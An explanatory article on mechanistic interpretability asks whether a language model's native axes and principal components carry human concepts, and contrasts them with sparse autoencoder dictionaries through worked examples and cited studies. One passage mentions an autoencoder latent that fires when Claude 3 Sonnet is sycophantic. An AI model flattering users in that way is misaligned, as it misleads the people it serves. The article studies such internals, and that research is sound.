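# Do a language model's own axes carry human concepts?

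## Activation axes, features and sparse autoencoders

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that every layer of the network then revises. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector. Its length is fixed, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number. Small models have hundreds of axes and large ones tens of thousands. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 (*A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, 2024). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these numbers to try to work out what a network has learned and how it arrives at its output.

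The question is whether the broad axes already present in that space carry concepts that a person can name. Someone could track one of the 4,096 numbers, or the value along the direction in which the activation vectors vary most, across thousands of sentences. The value might correspond to something recognisable, such as whether a noun is plural or a review is favourable, or it might equally reflect a mix of unrelated things.

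### The residual stream and its units

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running activation vector per token, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described as a communication channel between layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a normalisation step,

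$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the MLP in its classic form as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

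The weight matrix $W_1$ maps the stream to a longer list of numbers. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the stream, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets.

A unit is any single coordinate of an activation vector. Units inside the MLP layers, where $\sigma$ acts, are called neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that, halfway through a 50-layer model, there are therefore 100 neurons before the stream and 100 after it for each of its dimensions. Because the stream is such a bottleneck, they expected it to be unusually hard to interpret.

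### Rotating the axes

A basis is a choice of axes for describing points. The native basis has one axis per unit, but other bases describe the same points equally well. In an imaginary model with two units, "cats" has the activation vector (4, 3) and "cat" has (1, −1). The two differ by 3 on the first unit and by 4 on the second, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$.

We can now rotate the axes so that the new first coordinate is 0.6 times the old first plus 0.8 times the old second, and the new second coordinate is −0.8 times the old first plus 0.6 times the old second. "Cats" becomes (4.8, −1.4) and "cat" becomes (−0.2, −1.4). The distance between them is still 5, but they now differ only along the first axis. Grammatical number, which was spread across both native units, has its own axis after the rotation.

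The same holds in 4,096 dimensions. A rotation is a matrix $R$ for which $R^\top R = I$, the identity, and so

$$\|Rx - Ry\|^2 = (x-y)^\top R^\top R\,(x-y) = \|x-y\|^2.$$

A method that uses only the distances between points gives the same result in every rotated basis, so it cannot show whether the native axes are special.

Researchers call a basis privileged if its axes carry more meaning, or recur across models more, than randomly rotated axes do. Architecture is one possible cause. Inside an MLP, $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the vector just before this step changes the result. The residual stream has no such step. Rotating it and adjusting every matrix that connects to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, which is why the 2021 paper concluded that the stream has no privileged basis. Barez and colleagues still describe it that way.

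Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a trained model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached extreme values. This was unexpected, because if the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should spread thinly over all the coordinates. Yet randomly rotating a trained model hardly changed its prediction error, so the model evidently did not need its native axes to work. After ruling out normalisation and, with somewhat less certainty, rounding error, Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent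 in a small model, and the privileged basis disappeared. The symmetry argument is therefore right about the architecture but does not account for the effects of training. Extreme values show that a coordinate is unusual, but not whether it tracks anything a person could name.

### Concepts, features and superposition

For this question, a concept is a property that a person can name and label in text, such as sentiment or grammatical number. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not anyone can name it. Usage varies a good deal. Barez and colleagues allow concepts that have no human description, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for a single numerical coordinate.

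Features are hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, would be too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, a property that humans understand, would be too narrow because a protein-folding network might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet recognised. They settled loosely on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

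Much of the work on features assumes that each one corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, illustrate it with an image model: adding its vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a pink ball gives roughly its vector for a picture of both. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

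Individual units often fit this picture badly. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The two-unit example shows one possible reason. If the model stores two features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the units' axes, both units will respond to both features, and a suitable rotation will separate the features completely.

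Superposition is a different explanation, and no rotation undoes it. The hypothesis is that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap costs something, because an active feature looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. That cost stays low if few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) puts the required condition into one line:

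$$\text{active features} \ll \text{neurons} \ll \text{features}.$$

Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in a small network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

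The pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a modest threshold removes the 0.31s. But if two non-neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, the reading is only 0.19 along each of their directions and 0.62 along the direction of the inactive feature between them.

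This toy result shows that superposition can happen, but for large language models it remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for every feature. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. If so, a broad property, relevant to a large share of text, could have a direction largely to itself even where many other features overlap. The argument doesn't require that direction to be an individual unit or one of the directions of greatest variance.

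### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does store its features in superposition, finding them means finding more directions than the space has axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that attempts this. It learns to rebuild the first model's activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. In a standard form, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

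and training minimises, on average over many activation vectors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a list $z$, which records how active each latent, or dictionary entry, is. This list is usually several times longer than $h$. ReLU allows a latent's activity to be exactly zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activity and adds up the results, along with a constant offset, so the reconstruction $\hat h$ has the same form as the weighted sum of features above.

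The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. Alone, it would not limit the number of active latents, and a dictionary this large could reconstruct every vector from meaningless combinations of them. The second term is the sum of the activities in $z$ multiplied by $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number does not change under small adjustments, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

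An SAE could halve the penalty without switching off any latents by halving every entry of $z$ and doubling the length of every decoder column, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing each column at length 1. The penalty also reduces the activity of latents that should be strongly active, and this side effect is harder to remove. TopK SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $z$, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150.

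Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are closely related to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. Peng and colleagues explain that when an autoencoder has a linear encoder and decoder and a code shorter than its input, it minimizes reconstruction error by doing what PCA does. An SAE uses a longer code and constrains it to be sparse.

Two papers from autumn 2023 brought the method to language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) argued that there was little reason to expect features to line up with the units of the residual stream. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Latents in this early work had short descriptions such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific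 papers". To produce these descriptions, a person or another language model separately reads the passages that strongly activate a latent and proposes what they have in common.

### Intrinsic axes and intrinsic dimension

An intrinsic axis is a direction fixed by the model's own coordinates, activations or weights, so finding it doesn't require training a second model. Units are the axes of the native basis, one for each coordinate. Principal components are the mutually perpendicular directions along which a set of activation vectors varies most, in descending order. The singular vectors of a weight matrix such as $W_1$ are the perpendicular input directions that the matrix amplifies most, in descending order, and the output directions it maps them to. Singular vectors depend only on the weights, while principal components also depend on the text that a researcher feeds to the model.

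"Intrinsic dimension", a term from geometry, refers to a count rather than an axis. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) describes it as the minimum number of coordinates that specify a data point approximately without losing information. For example, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the days of the week arranged on a circle in activation space. A single number, the angle, specifies a position on a circle, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. PCA would need two axes to describe the circle, and neither axis alone would correspond to the day of the week.

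TwoNN, a widely used estimator, shows why the count cannot name an axis. For each of $n$ points it takes the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, divides it by the distance to the nearest, and calls the ratio $\mu_i$. The estimate, in the form that *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses, is

$$\hat k = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mu_i}.$$

In a space with many degrees of freedom, a point's second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than its nearest, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. The formula uses only distances, which rotation preserves, so rotating the space does not change the estimate.

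The two ways of counting dimensions can give very different results. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), intrinsic dimension stayed flat as models grew wider, while the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance rose in proportion to the width. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that a few straight axes will capture the data, let alone that people could name what those axes represent.

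### Recurrence and content

De Varda and colleagues separate two claims that people may be making when they call an axis "meaningful". The first is that the axis recurs, so that another model trained from a different random start or with a different architecture will have an axis that responds to the same sentences in much the same way. The second is that the axis matches a concept.

Neither claim implies the other. Several models could share an axis even if no one can describe what makes its value rise or fall. One model might also have a unit that tracks sentiment closely while a second model, trained from a different random initialization, spreads sentiment over hundreds of units. To check recurrence, a researcher can run the same sentences through both models and correlate their units, without any labels. Checking content requires an outside standard, such as human ratings of how pleasant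 a word's meaning is. In both tests, the native axes have to do better than randomly rotated ones.

De Varda and colleagues argue that a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things, may still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of all the units would. Its axis would then not be arbitrary, even though the unit would be far from a clean label for that concept.

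## Why finding meaningful axes differs from separating every feature

People examine a model's existing axes, such as its units and principal components, to learn what structure its representations have before anyone trains a second network on them. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) calls this a complementary question. A sparse autoencoder is a second network of this kind, meant to give every feature its own dictionary entry. An axis that blends several features can seem a poor substitute for such a dictionary, but examining it can still show how the model's own representations are structured.

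The argument for keeping the two projects apart has four premises:

1. An intrinsic axis carries a concept if its values track that concept's labels better than the values along randomly rotated axes do. One axis and one concept are enough.
2. A dictionary separates a model's features if every feature has an entry of its own and no entry mixes several.
3. A set of activation vectors can have an axis that carries a broad concept even if none of its axes isolates the finer features.
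4. A dictionary can isolate the finer features and still have no entry for the broad concept.

Therefore, success at either project does not imply success at the other. Premises 1 and 2 are definitions. Premises 3 and 4 are only claims that something is possible, so a small example can establish both.

Premise 1 requires an intrinsic axis, one fixed before anyone looks at the labels. Saglam and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activation vectors from 11 models to tell apart abstracts from six scientific fields. In the later layers, most of the 15 pairs of fields were perfectly separable, with computer science and electrical engineering the usual exception. Such a classifier searches all directions for one that fits the labels. Its success shows that a separating direction exists, which is a weaker result than finding that a unit or principal component already separates the fields.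 With thousands of dimensions, the search can even succeed by chance. Any two sets of points become trivially separable when there are fewer samples than dimensions, so the researchers left out two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts.

### Dog, bird, oak and rose

Suppose a model has one activation vector for each of four words: dog, bird, oak and rose. The inner product of two vectors, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, measures how far they point the same way. Let each vector have an inner product of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the other member of its kingdom and 0.1 with the members of the other kingdom:

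$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

PCA first centres the data by subtracting the average of the four vectors from each one, so that only their differences remain. It then finds the matrix's eigenvectors, which are patterns of weights on the four items that the matrix only rescales. Each eigenvector's scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is proportional to the variance along the corresponding component.

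The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) sets animals against plants. Multiplying it by dog's row gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4, and the other rows give the same number with the matching sign, so its eigenvalue is 1.4. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0) sets dog against bird and has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Oak against rose also has 0.4. Centring removes the one remaining pattern, in which all four weights are equal. The first component therefore holds 1.4 / 2.2, or 64%, of the variance. The four items have these scores:

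| Item | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Bird | 0.59 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Oak | −0.59 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Rose | −0.59 | 0 | −0.45 |

The first component separates animals from plants perfectly, but it gives dog and bird the same score. The other two components have equal eigenvalues, so any rotation within their plane describes the data equally well. They look as meaningful as the first in the table only because of the rotation I chose.

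Rotating both axes by 45 degrees gives an axis that separates dog and oak from bird and rose, and PCA does not favor either pair of axes.

A dictionary could have four entries, one for each item. Each input would activate a single entry, and the dictionary would reconstruct every input exactly and separate all four items. It would still have no entry for "animal". Someone could recover that concept by checking whether the dog or bird entry is active, but only after deciding that dogs and birds belong together.

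The sparsity penalty discourages the missing entry, the one for what dog and bird share. The penalty is proportional to total activity, which is 1 for dog when each item has its own entry. With a shared entry, the dictionary would have to build dog from two active entries, a shared part of length 0.89 and a remainder of length 0.45. That would raise the total to 1.34 without improving accuracy.

The example establishes premises 3 and 4, but its similarities are invented, and real activations are rarely so tidy. A component's large share of the variance also doesn't show that it is meaningful. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few extreme values can put up to 99.9% of a model's activation variance along the first principal component. In the four-item example, we can call the first component an animal axis because of the items' labels,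 not because it accounts for 64% of the variance.

### How dictionaries lose broad concepts

A smaller dictionary would have kept the animal entry. If a dictionary has only two entries and only one can be active at a time, the best choice is one entry for animals and one for plants, which together capture 80% of the vectors' squared length. A dictionary with four entries replaces these with dog, bird, oak and rose. Researchers call this feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a small SAE. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate latents for commas and question marks with no general latent for punctuation, and notes that enlarging the SAE makes the splitting worse.

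Splitting a feature into several latents can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to identify, and whether two latents or one is better depends on the purpose.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The SAE has a latent for the broad concept, but that latent fails to fire on some inputs where the concept is present, because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. Chanin and colleagues showed this in a toy setting with four features along perpendicular directions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed only how two features occurred together, so that feature 1 could occur only when feature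 0 did, as "dog" implies "animal". The latent for feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 had a direction that combined both features.

The arithmetic is the same as for the missing animal entry. If every decoder column has length 1, representing the two features with separate latents adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single latent along their combined direction adds $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and reconstructs the input just as well.

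The same thing happens in language models. In Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with "s". Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet on "short" it did not fire, and a latent specific to that word fired instead. The specific latent's direction included a small component along the "starts with S" direction. After the researchers removed this component, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to spell the word, which shows that the latent had been supplying the spelling information.

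They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always known, though they are a much narrower concept than sentiment. The mechanism requires only that one feature imply another and that training penalize each active latent, so it doesn't depend on spelling.

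SAE dictionaries don't always lose the broad entry. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for feature families, groups within a single SAE in which a parent latent covers a general topic and several children, each active less often than the parent, cover parts of it. They trained the SAEs on embeddings, single vectors that summarise a whole text, of about 425,000 abstracts in astrophysics and machine learning.

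To find the families, they counted how often each pair of latents was active on the same abstract, adjusted for how common the latents were, and discarded weak links. They kept the strongest links that connected the latents without forming loops, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent (the parent) to the rarer one (the child). A typical family had five to seven members. Depending on the SAE, 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family that a language model could describe accurately. In astrophysics, children typically appeared with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. In machine learning the hierarchy was much weaker, with a ratio of 1.2 to 3.5.

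Part of this structure comes from the procedure, which always makes the more frequent latent the parent. Even so, the families show that an SAE can keep a broad entry alongside narrow ones. This does not refute Premise 4, which is that the broad entry may be missing.

### When features should be sparse or dense

Whether a sparse latent best describes a broad property may depend on the data. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this. Each point on a $d$-dimensional grid stands for a possible input, and a random fraction $p$ of the points are occupied, meaning they are valid data. Neighbouring occupied points form clusters, and the same rule gives the right output for every input in a cluster. One cluster might correspond to writing Python code and another to playing chess.

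The outcome depends on a threshold. On a grid with many dimensions, a cluster that has just reached a new point can spread to $2d - 1$ further neighbours, each occupied with probability $p$. It keeps growing if it reaches more than one new point on average, so the threshold is approximately

$$p_c = \frac{1}{2d-1}.$$

With 100 dimensions, that is about 0.5%. Below the threshold, the data form many separate clusters, while above it, one giant cluster contains most of the data.

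A network that learns such data needs context features, which identify an input's cluster or subcluster, and component features, which locate the input within that cluster or subcluster. Brill also allows for surface features, such as memorised associations, that reflect the input's form. Brill's model predicts many context and component features below the threshold and few of either just above it. Far above the threshold, it predicts many component features but no context features.

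Below the threshold, most features should be sparse, which suits an SAE, because each input belongs to one cluster and the other clusters' features are irrelevant to it. Far above the threshold, features should be dense, because every input lies in the same cluster and the same component features apply to all of them. Brill therefore expects SAEs to be useful mainly below the threshold, and even there expects some features to be active together. For example, describing an input about a dog may require context features at several levels of generality and all the component features of its cluster.

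Brill's model gives a reason to look for dense structure that an SAE would describe badly, but a weaker reason to examine single axes. Its clusters have a fractal dimension of 4, so a component feature should generally need about four dimensions. A researcher examining one axis at a time could miss it, just as an SAE could. Nobody has measured where natural language falls relative to the threshold, and Brill compares the model with existing findings only qualitatively. The model explains how dense features could arise but doesn't show how common they are in language models.

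### Superposition and mixed axes

Premise 3 would matter little in practice if superposition turned every broad axis into a mixture. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), a study of networks that store signals such as images, states that PCA can return no more directions than there are neurons and forces them to be perpendicular, so it collapses any larger set of overlapping features. Klindt and colleagues similarly argue that if a model's neurons mix the variables that generated the data, the neurons will be less interpretable than those variables.

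A model has too few axes to give every feature its own, but a few broad properties might still have one each. In the four-item example, centring leaves three dimensions for six nameable properties (animal, plant, dog, bird, oak and rose), and the first component still exactly matches the difference between animals and plants.

But that match is fragile. Suppose the vectors also record whether a word opens a sentence, along a new perpendicular direction, with a value of 0.5 for dog and oak and −0.5 for bird and rose. This raises the eigenvalue for dog and oak against bird and rose from 0.4 to 1.4, which ties it with animal against plant. PCA could now return a first component with a positive score for dog, a negative one for rose and zero for the other two, which matches no recognisable concept. If the position signal were slightly stronger, it would become the first component and animal against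 plant would become the second. Broad axes can therefore mix two properties when they vary by similar amounts, and also when they tend to occur together in the text.

De Varda and colleagues reply that a unit's axis can be mixed without being arbitrary. Geometry shows how large the gap is between an arbitrary axis and a clean one. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines between a concept's direction and all the axes add up to 1, so a typical axis has a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. Even the best axis in a randomly rotated set would usually reach only about 0.06.

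A unit with a cosine of 0.2 to the sentiment direction would fall far outside that range, so its alignment would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the square of 0.2 is 0.04, so 96% of the unit's squared length would lie in directions unrelated to sentiment. It would therefore be a mistake to call it "the sentiment unit", even though it would pass a rotation test.

De Varda and colleagues found only a slight advantage for native axes over randomly rotated ones. When they matched units between different models, the average correlation was 0.27 for native axes and 0.25 for rotated ones, and it was higher for native axes in all 12 pairs. This result measures whether axes recur across models, so it cannot show that they match concepts, but it is evidence against the view that mixing makes the native axes arbitrary.

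### Concept Component Analysis

A more formal objection comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*. They treat concepts such as tense, sentiment and topic as hidden variables $z_1, \dots, z_\ell$ that generate text. A language model predicts the next token $y$ from the text so far, $x$, by comparing its final activation vector $f(x)$ with an output vector $g(y)$ for each possible token:

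$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}.$$

Under three conditions, they derive the approximation

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\big] + b.$$

Each term in the brackets lists the log-posteriors of one concept, which are the log-probabilities of its possible values given the text. For grammatical number, these would be the log-probabilities of singular and plural. The matrix $A$ mixes the lists, and $b$ is a constant. Each unit therefore holds a weighted sum of log-posteriors, possibly from every concept. A researcher would have to undo the mixing to recover a single concept.

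The result holds when the output vectors vary in enough directions to fill the space, the text almost completely determines the value of every concept, and the probabilities of the concepts differ only slightly from one next token to another. Liu and colleagues consider these conditions mild. The condition on the text seems hard to meet for short or ambiguous passages, since the prompt "The" leaves almost everything about its topic and sentiment open. The result applies to the vector that the model uses to predict the next token, so it does not directly cover earlier layers.

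Even if the approximation holds, the derivation can't establish whether the native axes carry concepts, because the symmetry of the residual stream applies here too. Rotating both $f$ and $g$ by the same matrix $R$ changes the mixing matrix to $RA$ but leaves every prediction unchanged. A unit will track a concept closely if that concept dominates the unit's row of $A$, but not if the row's weights are spread evenly. Only measurements on a trained model can distinguish these cases.

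Undoing the mixing requires further assumptions, because many combinations of mixing matrix and concepts produce the same activation vectors. The ambiguity grows if there are more concepts than dimensions. Liu and colleagues narrow the choice by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any text. Their method, ConCA, resembles an SAE but applies the sparsity penalty to an approximate exponential of the raw values, which behaves more like a probability. A log-posterior of 0 means that a concept is certainly present, so pushing the raw values towards zero would activate concepts instead of silencing them.

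On 27 counterfactual pairs of texts, each differing in a single concept, ConCA's best variant had correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 with estimates from classifiers trained on labels, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SAEs. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, it often did better than SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. These results are informative about how to separate concepts, but because the baselines were SAEs, they don't show how much would be lost by reading units or principal components directly.

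### Uses that need separation

Many practical uses of interpretability require changing one concept without affecting others. An engineer who wants to suppress "dog" but not "bird" can't use the animal axis, which doesn't distinguish them. O'Neill and colleagues needed similar separation in a search engine for scientific papers, where they raised the weight of one topic in a query and removed another while trying to preserve the rest of the query's meaning. For queries that stayed about equally close to the original, editing SAE latents was roughly 20% more accurate than asking a language model to rewrite the query.

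A dictionary can still miss some of the model's concepts, and which ones it misses depends partly on the SAE's design. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design makes assumptions about how concepts are laid out. A ReLU SAE assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. A TopK SAE assumes that concepts differ by angle and that each one occupies the same number of dimensions, which is a poor fit if truth occupies one dimension and the days of the week occupy two. In the paper's experiments, SAEs systematically missed concepts that violated these assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating an SAE's dictionary as the unique set of features, and different training runs on the same activations can produce different latents.

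Separating a feature also does not ensure that it corresponds to a concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses an SAE with 34 million latents that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent is active when the model is being sycophantic. A system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the latent need not represent that concept in the philosopher's sense, although it would meet the looser standard of a property that people can label in text. Other latents may carry information that is useful to the network but that people cannot easily interpret.

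When a task requires accurate detection of a single distinction and labels are available, a trained classifier may be preferable to both approaches. Saglam and colleagues trained a small network on final-layer activations to recognise harmful and manipulative prompts, and it reached 96.7% accuracy. In the first-letter experiments, no SAE latent matched a linear classifier trained for the task.

Whether a model's own axes are meaningful also matters for how researchers study it. De Varda and colleagues point out that if the axes are arbitrary, examining a single unit reveals no more than examining a random direction. If the axes are privileged, comparing two models only by distances misses part of what they have in common. Even an excellent feature dictionary would not settle which is true, because its entries can point in any direction.

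### When the difference in goals is a fair defence

The difference in goals is a fair answer to the complaint that an axis fails to isolate every feature. Someone who claims that the first component distinguishes animals from plants has not claimed anything about dogs and birds. They must still name the concept and the axis, and show that the axis does better than random ones on examples that weren't used to choose it. Conversely, someone who set out only to separate the four items has not failed if there is no entry for animals.

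Pointing to their different aims is an evasion when principal components and SAEs are proposed for the same task. If a researcher recommends a principal component for detecting sentiment, it can be compared with an SAE latent on the same texts, even though the SAE was also designed to separate thousands of other features. Peng and colleagues note that both methods also reconstruct activation vectors, so researchers can compare how accurately they do this with a given number of active values. Benchmarks already compare the methods on labelled concepts.

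Such a comparison has to record how many values each method uses. In the four-item example, the first component separates animals from plants with one number, and the dictionary does so equally well with two, the entries for dog and bird. With a thousand animals, a dictionary with a separate entry for each would need a thousand entries to make the same distinction, and someone would have to decide which entries to include. To tell the dog from the bird, however, one dictionary entry is enough, while the first component does no better than chance.

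## How to extract candidate axes

For a fair test of meaning, researchers must fix the axes before looking at the labels. Units need no extraction, but principal components and singular vectors must be computed, and the choices researchers make in computing them affect which axes they get.

### Choosing a layer and a text sample

The way activation vectors vary changes greatly with depth. Delisle and Tan measured the first principal component's share of the variance throughout Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers. It was 5% for the starting vectors, 91% to 93% in the middle layers and 6% after the final normalisation step. In three untrained copies it never rose much above 5%, so the concentration comes from training. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers would conclude that the model has one dominant axis, but the normalised output has no such axis.

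The text sample matters just as much, because a component can only reflect differences that occur in the sample. If every text is a neutral encyclopaedia article, sentiment hardly varies, so probably no component will track it, even if the model represents it well. Delisle and Tan took five million tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and cut each entry off at 128 tokens.

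They kept the vector of every token, which suits questions about words. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* instead uses only the last token of each sequence, because in these models only that token can draw on the whole text. Both approaches need a large sample. A set of $n$ vectors can vary along at most $n-1$ directions, so a model with 4,096 axes needs more than 4,096 vectors for PCA to return a full set of components, and many more for those components to be reliable.

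The next step is to centre the data by subtracting the mean vector $\mu$. Without centring, the leading direction mostly reflects how far the mean is from zero.

### Massive activations

Centring does not deal with massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. According to the research that Delisle and Tan review, early MLP layers write these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention largely regardless of the text. The first token is often an attention sink.

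A little arithmetic shows how so few tokens can take over the first component. Suppose ordinary vectors lie at an average squared distance of 1 from their mean, and one token in every 128 lies 100 away from that mean, always in the same direction. That token contributes a variance of about

$$\tfrac{1}{128}\cdot\tfrac{127}{128}\cdot 100^2 \approx 78,$$

which is 99% of the total. If the texts were 2,048 tokens long and still had one such token each, its share would fall to 83%. Real models show the same dilution. In Pythia-160M, the first component held 88% of the variance when Delisle and Tan used passages of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049.

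A component of this kind mainly measures the length (norm) of the activation vector. In Pythia-1.4B, its correlation with the norm was above 0.999. It is therefore worth plotting the norms before running PCA, and checking afterwards whether the highest and lowest scores on the first component belong to the same few positions in every text.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. Delisle and Tan recomputed the first component without it, and then also without special tokens, such as the marker that some models add at the start of a text. The table gives the first component's share of the variance for passages of up to 128 tokens.

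| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position works for GPT-2 and Llama but makes little difference for Pythia or Qwen, where other tokens also carry extreme values. It can also fail for Llama. When the researchers ran Llama without its start marker and dropped the first position, the first component still held 91% of the variance.

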